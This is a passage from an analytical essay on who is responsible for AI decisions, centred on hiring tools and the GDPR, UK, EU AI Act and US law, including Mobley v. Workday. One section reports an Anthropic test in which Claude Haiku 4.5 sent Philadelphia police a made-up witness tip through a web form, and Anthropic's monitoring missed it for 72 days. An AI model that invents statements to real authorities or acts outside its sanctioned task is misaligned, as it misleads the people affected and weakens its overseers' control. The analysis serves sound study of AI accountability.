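3. Fairness, safety and human control are features of what happens as a result and of how it comes about.
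4. To describe, judge or govern something properly, one must take in everything on which these features depend.
5. So nobody can properly describe, judge or govern an AI system apart from the people who build, inform and use it.
6. Only people can be morally responsible.
7. So the people in the system are responsible for what it does.

The first steps of the argument are hard to deny. In *Relational Artificial Intelligence*, Dignum (2022) compares an algorithm to a recipe, which cannot make an apple pie by itself. The pie also depends on the cook's skill and the ingredients, just as an AI system's results depend on its data and on the choices of the people who developed, trained and selected the algorithm.

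Kudina and van de Poel illustrate the argument with the fairness of an algorithm that looks for possible welfare fraud. Researchers have proposed several conflicting mathematical measures of fairness, so someone has to decide which kinds of unfairness matter most for the people affected. Even a well-chosen measure doesn't make an agency's decisions fair on its own. Two agencies using the same software could treat the same family very differently, depending on whether officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, whether the agency gives priority to finding fraud or to avoiding false accusations, and whether citizens can object and appeal.

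The demand to include *everything* is weaker. Who gets a job also depends on local schools, the housing market and train services, and no auditor of hiring software would include them all. Kudina and van de Poel accept that systems exist at different scales, such as the worldwide banking system, one bank or a single branch, so an investigator has to choose a boundary. A more defensible premise would require her to include whatever could change the answer to her question, and would let her leave out people who make no difference to it.

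The last step does not follow, because even if only people can be responsible for a rejection, it is possible that nobody is. Dignum writes that ethical AI gives people and organisations more responsibility, and that the artefact "cannot be separated" from its socio-technical ecosystem. The second claim does not imply the first without a reason to think that somebody always meets the conditions for responsibility.

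### Four claims that people run together

The claim that AI cannot be separated from people may mean that people cause what the system does, that they are parts of it, that nobody can explain its behaviour without referring to them, or that they remain responsible for it.

Someone can cause a result without being part of the system. Dignum's cook affects the pie but isn't part of it, and a guest can judge the pie without meeting her. Kudina and van de Poel describe a system as elements that function together to fulfil a shared goal. The recruiter fits this description, but it doesn't cover a man who got a job in 2015, may have died since, and whose record the vendor used to train the tool.

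A person can also be part of the system without being a cause of every result. The recruiter is part of the firm's hiring system, but the applicant who scored 64 would have been rejected no matter who the recruiter was.

Whether an explanation has to mention people depends on what it is supposed to explain. Suppose this applicant took a career break and the tool deducted ten points for it. That deduction explains why he scored 64 instead of 74. To explain why the model penalizes career breaks, we may have to look at the managers whose decisions it learned from. To explain why 64 meant rejection, we have to mention the manager who set the cut-off at 70 and the eight hours she gave the recruiter. Herrmann (2024) concludes in *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI* that other people, as well as the system, should help to explain what an AI does. This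 is clearly right for the cut-off, because the software stores the number 70 but not the reason the manager chose it.

Responsibility depends on what people knew or could have found out, and on what they could have changed, which is roughly the test in the tracing condition. It does not follow from any of the other claims. A data labeller who carefully followed vague instructions may have helped to cause an unfair score without deserving blame. An accrediting body that approved a discriminatory tool may deserve blame even though it is not part of any firm's hiring system.

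For the applicant who scored 64, the four claims pick out different people:

| Person | Helped cause the rejection? | Part of the firm's hiring system? | Needed to explain it? | Responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man hired in 2015 whose record trained the tool | Very slightly | No | Only as one record among many | No |
| Labeller with vague instructions | Perhaps | No | Perhaps, for the score | Hardly |
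| Vendor's engineer who knew about the ten points | Yes | Arguably | Yes, for the score | Yes, if she told nobody |
| Manager who chose 70 | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the cut-off | Yes |
| Recruiter who never saw the file | No | Yes | Only through her limited hours | Only if she could and should have opened it |

A firm asked which human was involved would most naturally name the recruiter. She is part of the system, but she has a weaker connection to this rejection than anyone else at the firm.

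### How earlier managers get into the score

A model that learns from examples needs a *label* for each one, meaning the answer it should learn to predict. For a hiring tool, the ideal label would be "good at the job", but a firm has no such record for people it turned down. It does know whom it hired, and if the developer uses "hired" as the label, the model learns to estimate how likely earlier managers would have been to hire someone with a given CV.

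Imagine 1,000 past applicants, of whom 200 had a career break and 800 did not. Half of each group could do the job well. The managers never hired anyone unsuitable, but they hired 60% of the suitable people without a break and only 30% of the suitable people with one. Because they hired only suitable people, in each group

P(hired) = P(suitable) × P(hired | suitable),

where the last term is the chance that a suitable person got the job. This gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for people without a break and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for people with one.

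On the right-hand side, P(suitable) describes the applicants and P(hired | suitable) describes the managers. The hiring records contain only the product of the two. A developer who finds 0.15 in those records can't tell whether people with career breaks were half as likely to be suitable or managers were half as willing to hire them. The model turns this product into a score, and a recruiter will probably read the score as a fact about the applicant.

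The usual way of testing a model would not reveal the problem, because it would compare the model with the same managers whose judgement it copied. Developers hold back some of the records, use the model to predict them and compare its predictions with what happened. In this example the model would do very well, since it predicts that managers will hire 15% of people with a career break, which is the share they actually hired.

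Deleting any mention of career breaks may not help, because the dates of each job still show them. The developer could instead use annual reviews as the label, but managers write those too, and only people the firm hired have them. To separate the applicants' suitability from the managers' preferences, the firm would need new evidence, such as results from a work test given to a random sample of applicants, including some the system scored low.

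Some hiring tools only compare a CV with a job advertisement. They don't use the firm's past hires as labels, so its managers' preferences affect the score mainly through the wording of the advertisement. Kudina and van de Poel claim more generally that training data inevitably reflect people's beliefs and expectations. That is probably true, but a firm learns much less from it than from the two factors above, which show whose judgement is in the score and what evidence would expose it.

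The example also tests the strongest version of the inseparability argument. Johnson and Verdicchio hold that an AI artefact cannot be biased or unbiased, because ethical concepts apply only to sociotechnical systems. Their example is an algorithm that shows a job advertisement equally often to different groups. Whether this is fair depends on how someone chose the groups, what the advertisement says, how many qualified people have internet access and many other factors outside the code.

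They are right about the advertisement, but their conclusion goes too far. The trained model would give people with career breaks the lower score on any computer, even if no firm ever used it. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos too high is inaccurate while still in its box, although the kilogram is a human convention. Similarly, we can call the model biased relative to a stated standard without watching a firm use it. People have to choose the standard, and nobody loses a job until a firm acts on the scores, but an engineer can still find the fault in the model.

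### Five abstraction traps

Engineers routinely treat a component as a box with inputs and outputs and ignore everything else, a habit known as *abstraction*. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and colleagues argued that this habit causes trouble when the goal is fairness, because fairness often depends on the details engineers leave out. They named five traps, which the table illustrates using the firm with 1,000 applications.

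| Trap | The mistake | How the firm could make it |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Modelling only part of the system that has to be fair | It checks the scores for fairness but ignores the cut-off and the recruiter's choices |
| Portability | Reusing a tool in a setting for which it wasn't built | It scores nurses with a tool trained on sales staff |
| Formalism | Treating a mathematical measure as the full meaning of a social concept | It equalises pass rates between groups but gives nobody a way to object |
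| Ripple effect | Overlooking how a tool changes the behaviour around it | Applicants start copying the advertisement into their CVs |
| Solutionism | Assuming that the best answer involves technology | It never considers paying for a second recruiter |

Chen and Metcalf describe two cases that fit this argument. In one, Duke University Hospital introduced a machine-learning program to help clinicians identify sepsis, an often deadly condition that is hard to diagnose. Its designers had planned around the authority of physicians, but nurses and medical technicians did most of the work of dealing with the program and interpreting its output, and the staff had to repair the disruption to their routines. This looks like a framing mistake that the staff partly made up for.

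The other case shows a ripple effect. In 2016 US lawmakers, hoping to reduce fraud and waste, required home health aides paid through Medicaid, the public insurance programme, to use an app that tracks their location and logs their activities. But much of an aide's work cannot be divided into tasks for an app to count, and aides felt burdened and watched. Case studies like these can show how a design fails when it leaves people out, but not how many such designs fail and how many work well.

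Calling the separation of AI from people a trap is also a more modest claim than calling it impossible, because a careful person can avoid a trap. Selbst and colleagues recommend drawing the boundary of a design to include social actors, but designers still have to decide what to leave outside it.

### Testing a model on its own

Laboratory tests find faults in models, which counts against the view that nobody can properly judge a model apart from people. A vendor could discover the ten-point deduction in an afternoon by giving its model pairs of CVs that differ only in a career break. Adding a recruiter to this test would make the fault harder to find, because her preferences would also affect the results.

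Chen and Metcalf don't dispute this. They call technology and society "inextricable", but they also call sociotechnical analysis a complement to technical analysis, which is still needed to find out whether the code works and meets its specification. They consider sociotechnical analysis particularly relevant once a system is in use and affects people outside the laboratory. In a footnote, they agree with scholars who regard even a laboratory system as sociotechnical, but they keep the distinction between questions before and after deployment because it is useful for policy. This is sensible, though it weakens their claim that technology and society are inextricable.

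Hiring software is easiest to judge apart from its users when they have the least control over the result. If it automatically rejects every applicant who scores below 70, a laboratory test of the model and the cut-off together predicts almost perfectly who will be rejected, because nobody can intervene. If it only ranks the files, the same test predicts much less, because the recruiter can still open any file. Finding out what happens to applicants then requires studying recruiters as they use the tool.

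### Could the software itself be the agent?

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued that a moral agent does not need a mind. For them, whether something is an agent depends on the *level of abstraction*, the set of features an observer considers. At a given level, an agent interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state unprompted, and can change the rules by which it does so. It is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil.

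This contradicts Johnson's view of agency, but only part of the inseparability argument. Floridi and Sanders separate *accountability* from *responsibility*. Software can be accountable in the sense that it is the source of a harm, and people can respond by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. They do not claim that software can be responsible in the sense that would make blame appropriate. So they could accept that only people are morally responsible, and add that investigators may identify software as the source of a harm without first finding a person at fault.

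Johnson worried that people who overlook the human intentions behind a computer system will miss its moral character. Her worry is justified when a firm's only explanation is "the algorithm rejected him". Kudina and van de Poel take a middle position. They include artificial agents among the parts of an AI system but regard humans as the moral agents, although the technology helps shape their moral decisions. This seems sufficient for the hiring tool. An engineer can treat the model as the source of the ten-point deduction and correct it, while somebody else asks why the firm bought the tool without checking it.

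### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that even if only people can be responsible, it does not follow that the people in the system are responsible. People can be responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and have control over it. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer is responsible for defects and the operator for how it is used. But a machine that keeps learning may behave in ways that neither could have predicted, because its behaviour depends on what it has encountered since leaving the factory. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept harms for which nobody is responsible.

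Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that using them would be unethical because neither the programmer, the commanding officer nor the machine could properly take responsibility for a war crime. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher described a related problem in which people want to punish someone after a serious harm but may find no suitable target.

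One reply is that people can often predict that a machine will be unpredictable. A dog owner who knows his dog bites is to blame for leaving the gate open, even if he doesn't know whom it will bite. Likewise, a firm that uses a tool it cannot predict has chosen to take a risk with other people's applications. Daniel Tigard went further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that our practices of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to deal with new technology.

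The reply changes what the firm is responsible for. The firm can be blamed for running an unreasonable risk, but if it tested the tool thoroughly and a bad rejection still occurred, there may be nobody to blame. In *The Risks of Autonomous Machines* (2023), Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp accept that nobody is to blame for some harms, and argue that when blame is appropriate, it falls indirectly on people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the real danger is a *control gap*, which exists when a machine's risks are higher than is morally acceptable.

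This seems the better way to think about hiring tools. Matthias's problem is worst when a machine keeps learning during use, but a vendor can stop a hiring model from learning before the firm starts using it. The firm then has time to test the model, and if it doesn't, not knowing how the model behaves is a poor excuse.

Kudina and van de Poel summarise work by Santoni de Sio and colleagues on automated driving, which distinguishes gaps in four kinds of responsibility: blameworthiness, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. In the case of the CV parser that misread dates in an unusual layout, each engineer did a defensible job, so perhaps nobody deserves blame. Someone at the firm could still explain to the applicant what went wrong, the firm could account for it to a regulator, and a manager could take on the task of preventing a repeat. An applicant who wants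 his file read properly may care more about these forms of responsibility than about blame.

### When everyone is involved

Chen and Metcalf want the sociotechnical view to expand responsibility, so that developers, deployers and regulators all answer for how a machine affects the society around it. The danger is that each will blame the others. The vendor can truthfully say that the firm chose the cut-off, the manager that the vendor designed the score, and the recruiter that she never saw the file. Chen and Metcalf themselves note that some technologists have arguably used the word "sociotechnical" to dismiss social problems as outside an engineer's responsibilities.

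Defenders can reply that sharing responsibility among more people needn't make any of them less responsible. If two caretakers both know that a fire door is locked and both leave it, each can be fully to blame. This is a good reply about blame, but the rejected applicant still doesn't know whom to write to. Dignum says that the "social component" of the ecosystem should take responsibility, which doesn't identify anyone the applicant can contact. The firm has to decide in advance who tests the tool, who may change the cut-off and who answers complaints. The inseparability argument is a reason to assign these tasks, but the firm can't use it to work out who should do which.

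A firm could also misuse the claim that people are parts of every AI system. It might argue that, because some human takes part in every rejection, it never makes a purely automated decision. The UK's data protection regulator does not accept that designers' involvement is enough, and the campaign group Article 36 had already made the same point about weapons. Because the claim applies to every AI system, it can't be used to distinguish the well-controlled ones from the rest.

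### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, sent the Philadelphia police an invented witness report about a real murder during an automated test run by Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's description of the task as "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One of these pages concerned an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the website gave no description of the killer.

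Anthropic had instructed the model not to log in, open accounts, buy anything, give out personal data or make destructive submissions. According to the passage Bot Mutiny quotes, these instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

The harm was small. The police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). But Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not find the tip in its own test logs until 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. The police called the delay unacceptable.

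Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days later, lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour. The company judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. It also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

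The inseparability argument explains much of this. A headline about an AI that lied to the police leaves out the people who chose random live websites, let the model act on them and wrote an incomplete list of prohibitions. Without those choices there would have been no tip. The choices also explain why the police were exposed to the test, which no examination of the model could reveal.

It doesn't explain why the model made up a sighting. The instructions allowed the model to fill in a form but didn't ask for a false witness statement, and a different model might have left the page alone. Fortune reports that Anthropic attributes most of the behaviours in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. That doesn't obviously fit this case, since no restriction prevented the model from filling in the form. One could investigate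 by running the same instructions many times with several models on an offline copy of the page. If Haiku 4.5 regularly invented tips and the others didn't, the explanation would have to involve something particular to that model. People trained all the models, so human involvement would explain the difference only if someone could identify what Haiku 4.5's trainers did differently.

The case also makes it hard to say exactly what the system included. The website's spam marking did more to limit the harm than anything Anthropic did that summer. But Kudina and van de Poel define a system as parts that work together towards a shared goal, and the police did not know about Anthropic's test, let alone share its goal. On that definition, something outside the system largely determined how much damage the system did.

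Responsibility is easier to place here than in hiring. Anthropic built the model, wrote the instructions and ran the test, so it had no vendor or customer to blame. Matthias could say, probably correctly, that nobody there was able to predict this particular tip. But plenty of webpages have forms, so Anthropic could have predicted that a model told to make up tasks on random pages would eventually submit a form it shouldn't. It is fair to hold the company responsible for running that risk on live websites, and for the 72 days the evidence sat in its logs.

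People were therefore extensively involved, but they had poor control over this action. Nobody approved the tip before it went out or noticed it soon afterwards. Anthropic presumably banned destructive submissions so that the test would not harm anyone outside the company, but the model's behaviour did not track that reason. A ban on all form submissions would have been much easier to enforce, though the test would then have covered fewer of the tasks people do on websites.

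## What the law accepts as human involvement, and whom it holds responsible

A judge hearing a rejected applicant's claim has to decide how much human control is enough, a question philosophers can leave open. Data protection law in the EU and the UK gives people extra rights when software alone makes a decision about them, so courts and regulators have had to work out when a human really took part. Discrimination law and the newer statutes on AI deal more with who is responsible for the result. The tests differ, and a firm can pass one and fail another with the same hiring tool.

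### The European rule on decisions by software alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the example of online recruiting without human intervention. An organisation may still take such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with her, if a law authorises it, or if she explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

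Many disputes over Article 22 are about the word "solely". According to guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities last revised in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid the article by "fabricating" human involvement. A firm therefore cannot pay someone to press a button after every score and claim that a human took each decision. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

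Article 22 doesn't apply if a human takes part meaningfully before a decision is made. If nobody does, the applicant can usually ask for a human review afterwards, which may help him more than earlier involvement would. If the firm that automatically rejects 800 people tells them all that they can ask for a review, and 20 do, the recruiter would need three hours and 20 minutes at ten minutes a file. Giving all 800 the same attention beforehand would take her more than 133 hours. But applicants rarely know when their scores are wrong, so the people who ask may not be the ones the tool misjudged.

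### When the score is already the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells the result to lenders. After a lender refused one applicant a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on them and delete any errors. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

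The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed in December 2023 (case C-634/21). It ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was poor. The judges also worried that people would lose protection if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender would have to but generally wouldn't have the information to do so.

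This reasoning is easy to apply to hiring when the cut-off is automatic. Nobody at the firm considers an applicant who scored 64, so the firm draws on his score as strongly as possible. The 200 people above the cut-off are harder to classify, because the court didn't say how much weight is too much, and the answer depends on what the recruiter does with their files.

The ruling may not apply to every hiring vendor, though. SCHUFA decides for itself why and how it scores people, which makes it a *controller* in data protection law. A vendor that scores applications on an employer's instructions may be only a *processor*, and the duties in Article 22 would then stay with the employer.

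The court added to the right to an explanation in February 2025, in a case about the Austrian branch of the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of her credit assessment. The court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. If the agency claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the customer's interest in an explanation against the agency's interest in secrecy.

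### Reviewers in Krakow

Uber deactivated the accounts of several drivers it accused of fraud. Uber said specialists at its Krakow office had reviewed the evidence before each decision, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. But in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that, on the evidence Uber had offered, the human involvement amounted to little more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber hadn't shown how well qualified its reviewers were, and nobody had heard the drivers' side before the decisions.

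On the same day, the court ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to give drivers meaningful information about how its automated decisions used the fraud probability score and earnings profile it kept for each driver.

The Uber ruling matters most for what a company has to prove. Uber lost even though it could name a team, a place and a procedure. A firm that tells a court its recruiter makes the final decision would need records to support this, such as which files she opened, for how long, and how often she went against the score.

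### The UK's test

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but replaced it on 5 February 2026 with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. The ICO, quoted by the legal blog Inside Privacy, describes the change as "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A UK employer may now reject job applicants automatically without their consent, although restrictions remain on using sensitive data, such as health records. The employer must tell applicants about such decisions and let them give their views, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

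Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this definition must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The government can also decide by regulation whether human involvement counts as meaningful in particular kinds of case.

*Meaningful human involvement*, part of the ICO's report on recruitment, sets out the regulator's own test. A human must be able to really influence the decision before it takes effect, and must have the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. Someone who applies the system's result without considering whether it was appropriate does not count. In one of the ICO's cases, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every score, but only glances at the red candidates before rejecting them. The ICO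 treats those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked on each one and had access to every candidate's answers.

The recruiter with 1,000 files would have trouble with this test however the firm set up its tool. If the tool rejects everyone below 70, nobody considers the 800 applicants it rejects. If it only ranks the files and she stops after 200, the other 800 rejections are still solely automated, even though she could have scrolled further. If it proposes ten people and she reads only their files, the 990 rejections are solely automated too. If it shows a score beside every file, she can take part in every decision, but she has only 29 seconds for each. The ICO's test sets no minimum time, but a person who has half a minute to read a CV, compare it with a score and decide would struggle to show that she had weighed anything.

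The ICO lets an employer either involve a human meaningfully in the decision about *each* candidate or accept that it is deciding automatically and apply the safeguards, so the firm does not have to hire more recruiters. Most of the employers the ICO examined thought they were doing the first, but the evidence it saw suggested they were not. For the applicant who scored 64, an employer that openly automates and offers a review could be better than one that claims a human read his file.

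The ICO published its fuller guidance on these articles, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), as a draft on 31 March. The consultation closed on 29 May (ICO, 2026), and the guidance was still a draft in June. It will feed into a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which the law firm Burges Salmon (2026) expected later in the year. A firm can rely on the wording of Article 22A now, but the details of the ICO's interpretation will probably change.

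### Why designing the tool does not count

Hiring managers and psychologists often help design and configure the models that produce suitability scores. The ICO does not accept this alone as meaningful involvement in a score or recommendation, because design happens long before any decision about a real person, "so it cannot directly influence or alter a specific outcome".

This seems to conflict directly with the inseparability argument, whose defenders count the same people as parts of the system. The ICO's reason is also too strong as worded. The manager who set the cut-off at 70 altered a specific outcome, though she didn't know whose. If she had chosen 60, the recruiter could have read the file of the applicant who scored 64.

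The manager could not notice anything about this particular applicant in advance. The applicant may have done two years of relevant work under an unusual job title. A person reading his file can see this and advance him without changing the result for anyone else. The safeguards in UK law rely on this ability, since making representations is pointless if they go to someone who chose a cutoff last spring and will never look at the case.

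The inseparability argument therefore concerns who helped produce the rejection and might have to answer for it, while the ICO's test concerns whether anyone could still respond to this applicant before the firm turned him down. For the 800, many people helped produce the outcome, but nobody could respond to the individual. The two positions would contradict each other only if being part of the system always counted as human involvement, in which case Parliament's safeguards would protect nobody.

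The exclusion does not excuse the designers either. The firm must still process data fairly and accurately, and a badly chosen cut-off may also be unlawful discrimination.

A harder conflict exists with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who allow people to exercise control from a distance through choices they make in advance. Their standard and the UK's can give opposite verdicts on the same rejection:

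| How the firm rejects someone | Meaningful involvement in UK law? | Meaningful control under tracking and tracing? |
|---|---|---|
| The manager has tested the scores and cut-off and answers for them; nobody reads low-scoring files | No | Possibly |
| The recruiter clicks "reject" on every low score | No | Her click adds almost nothing |
| The recruiter weighs every file, but nobody knows that the score penalises career breaks | Probably | Doubtful |
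| The recruiter weighs every file and knows the tool's faults | Yes | Probably |

The third row shows a weakness in the legal test, because the recruiter may have authority, discretion and ordinary competence and still absorb a bias she cannot see. The first row shows a drawback of the philosophical theory, which could approve a system in which no applicant with unusual circumstances is ever considered individually. To satisfy both, a firm would have to test its settings in advance and give someone time to depart from them.

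Timing can't fully explain the ICO's position either. Employers also set their yes-or-no "kill questions" before anyone applies, yet the ICO doesn't count the results as decisions at all. A cut-off of 70 is just as fixed, but the firm applies it to a score from an evaluation that no human made.

### How the EU AI Act divides the work of oversight

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight of high-risk systems, including hiring tools, between the developer and the customer. Article 14 requires the developer, which the Act calls the provider, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The developer builds some oversight measures into the product and identifies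 others for the customer to put in place.

Article 26 requires the deployer to use the system according to its instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor how the system works, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people when it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. Article 86 lets people ask the deployer to explain the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them.

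In the hiring example, the vendor would have to provide a way to open and restore a rejected file, and the firm would have to appoint somebody able to use it. The recruiter's eight hours presumably count as "support", which would make them the firm's responsibility. If the vendor never disclosed that its tool reads scanned CVs badly, even a well-trained recruiter with plenty of time might miss the resulting errors, and the vendor would be at fault.

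A firm could comply with these articles and still make decisions that the GDPR treats as solely automated. For example, it could appoint a capable overseer who studies rejection patterns every week and can halt the tool, while the tool rejects individuals whose cases no one has considered. The overseer might do a lot of good, but Article 22 would still apply to each rejection.

These duties don't yet bind anyone using a hiring tool. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), came into force six days earlier. It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in employment, education and credit assessment, as National Law Review reports. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same date. The GDPR applies in the meantime.

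The Act also does little to settle who compensates an applicant. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive on liability for harm caused by AI, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

### Can an applicant sue the vendor?

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening software from the US vendor Workday. He says he was rejected every time. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

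US discrimination statutes mainly bind employers, but they define "employer" to include "any agent" of one. Judge Rita Lin relied on those words in July 2024, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She held that a vendor can be liable as an agent if employers have delegated to it a function they traditionally perform, such as rejecting candidates. She ruled that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's software did more than mechanically apply the employers' criteria. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the allegations are true, so she did not decide whether the software had rejected him.

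Judge Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical case in which a vendor knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out every graduate of a historically Black college, and the employers don't know it does this. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the discrimination to be liable for it as intentional. Under Workday's position, the employers would then escape liability because they didn't know, and the vendor because it wasn't an employer. The judge wrote that the agency theory exists to address this gap. She also saw no basis in the statutes for treating software differently from a person going through CVs in an office, since the function the employer has handed over is what counts.

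This is a legal answer to one kind of responsibility gap. It doesn't require deciding whether software can be a moral agent, because the legal agent is Workday, a company that can pay damages.

Chang (2026) reports in *Algorithm as Agent* that the claims of intentional discrimination failed, but those of *disparate impact* survived. A practice has a disparate impact if it disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone meant it to. Chang proposes using the "decisional weight" of a vendor's product to determine whether the vendor is liable or merely supplies a tool. A searchable database of candidates has no decisional weight, while software that rejects people before any human sees them has a great deal. A recommendation falls in between, depending on what recruiters do with it. If they are free to reject the advice but almost never do, Chang would treat the vendor as an agent.

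An agent acts under somebody else's control. Chang argues that an employer meets this requirement even though it can't control scoring rules that the vendor keeps secret, because agency law requires only a *right* of control. The employer keeps that right, Chang says, because it can end the contract, switch features off, audit the results and override individual decisions.

Chang's account requires far less control than tracking does. On that account, a head of recruitment who cannot get the vendor to stop penalising career breaks would still have enough control to make the vendor her firm's agent. The two standards don't conflict, because they serve different purposes. A low threshold for control in agency law makes it easier to hold a vendor liable, but if meaningful human control also had a low threshold, a firm could more easily claim that its control was adequate.

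Chang also treats the agreement among Judge Lin, California's civil rights regulators and Mobley's lawyers as strong evidence for the theory. But the three were hardly independent, since the regulators finalised their definition of an agent after her order and the lawyers were trying to win in her court.

### Where the Workday case stands

In May 2025 Judge Lin gave preliminary approval for a nationwide group claim of age discrimination against Workday. In January 2026 Workday argued that federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, a view two federal appeals courts have taken, according to HR Dive. Judge Lin rejected the argument, and in March Workday asked for permission to appeal early.

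In June 2026 she also let claims under California's employment discrimination law proceed. Workday had argued that its liability must depend on its customers' liability. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she relied on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision to hold that an agent is directly liable for its own conduct. If other courts agree, an applicant in California won't need to prove a case against each employer before pursuing the vendor.

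Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the latest filings, dated 10 November 2026. Workday asked the judge to break up the age claim, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse wider classes that could include millions of applicants. It calls itself a vendor "that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that each customer switches on and configures the features itself, and that there is no evidence the software scored most of the people who joined. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

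In one argument, Workday points out that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This shows that a rejection alone is poor evidence of what the software did, but it doesn't show that the features made no difference, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing anyway. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants advanced with the features on and off, but Workday notes that the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages.

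Much of this dispute, like the UK's test, depends on whether recruiters really consider people with low scores. A British employer would like to show that they do to stay outside Article 22A, and Workday would like to show it to deny that it decided anything. Records of how often recruiters opened and advanced low-scoring applicants would be useful evidence in both situations. A vendor is often well placed to design its software to keep these records.

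### California and Colorado

Chang notes that California's employment discrimination regulations of October 2025 define an agent as anyone who exercises a function traditionally exercised by the employer, including through an automated system. The state's separate privacy regulations cover what counts as a human decision.

Those privacy rules, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), took effect on 1 January 2026. The part on automated decisions applies to employers from 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Littler. It covers technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to decide "without human involvement" (Faegre Drinker, 2025). According to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, a reviewer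 counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it and weighs it with other information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If a firm's reviewers meet these conditions, it is exempt from the rules on automated decisions, which otherwise require risk assessments, notices and certain opt-out and access rights.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies when a tool "materially influences" a *consequential decision*, such as one about access to a job, a loan or public benefits. The tool's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. Human review does not automatically exempt a decision, as the law firm ZwillGen points out, though a company might argue that a tool had no material influence if someone independently judged every case.

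In the hiring example, the firm could not avoid the statute just by showing that the recruiter made the final decision about the 200, because the cut-off had already determined whose files she would read. But the statute excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for human review without producing a score, recommendation or other influential inference. The firm and an applicant might disagree about whether choosing what to leave out of a summary is an inference.

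Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, the firm must describe the tool's role in plain language. The applicant may then correct wrong personal data and ask for *meaningful human review*. He would have good reason to ask, since the parser misread his dates, which are facts. He has no right to have the score itself corrected, because the statute exempts opinions, predictions and scores. The firm must offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and an employer with 800 rejections would probably argue that reviewing them all is not.

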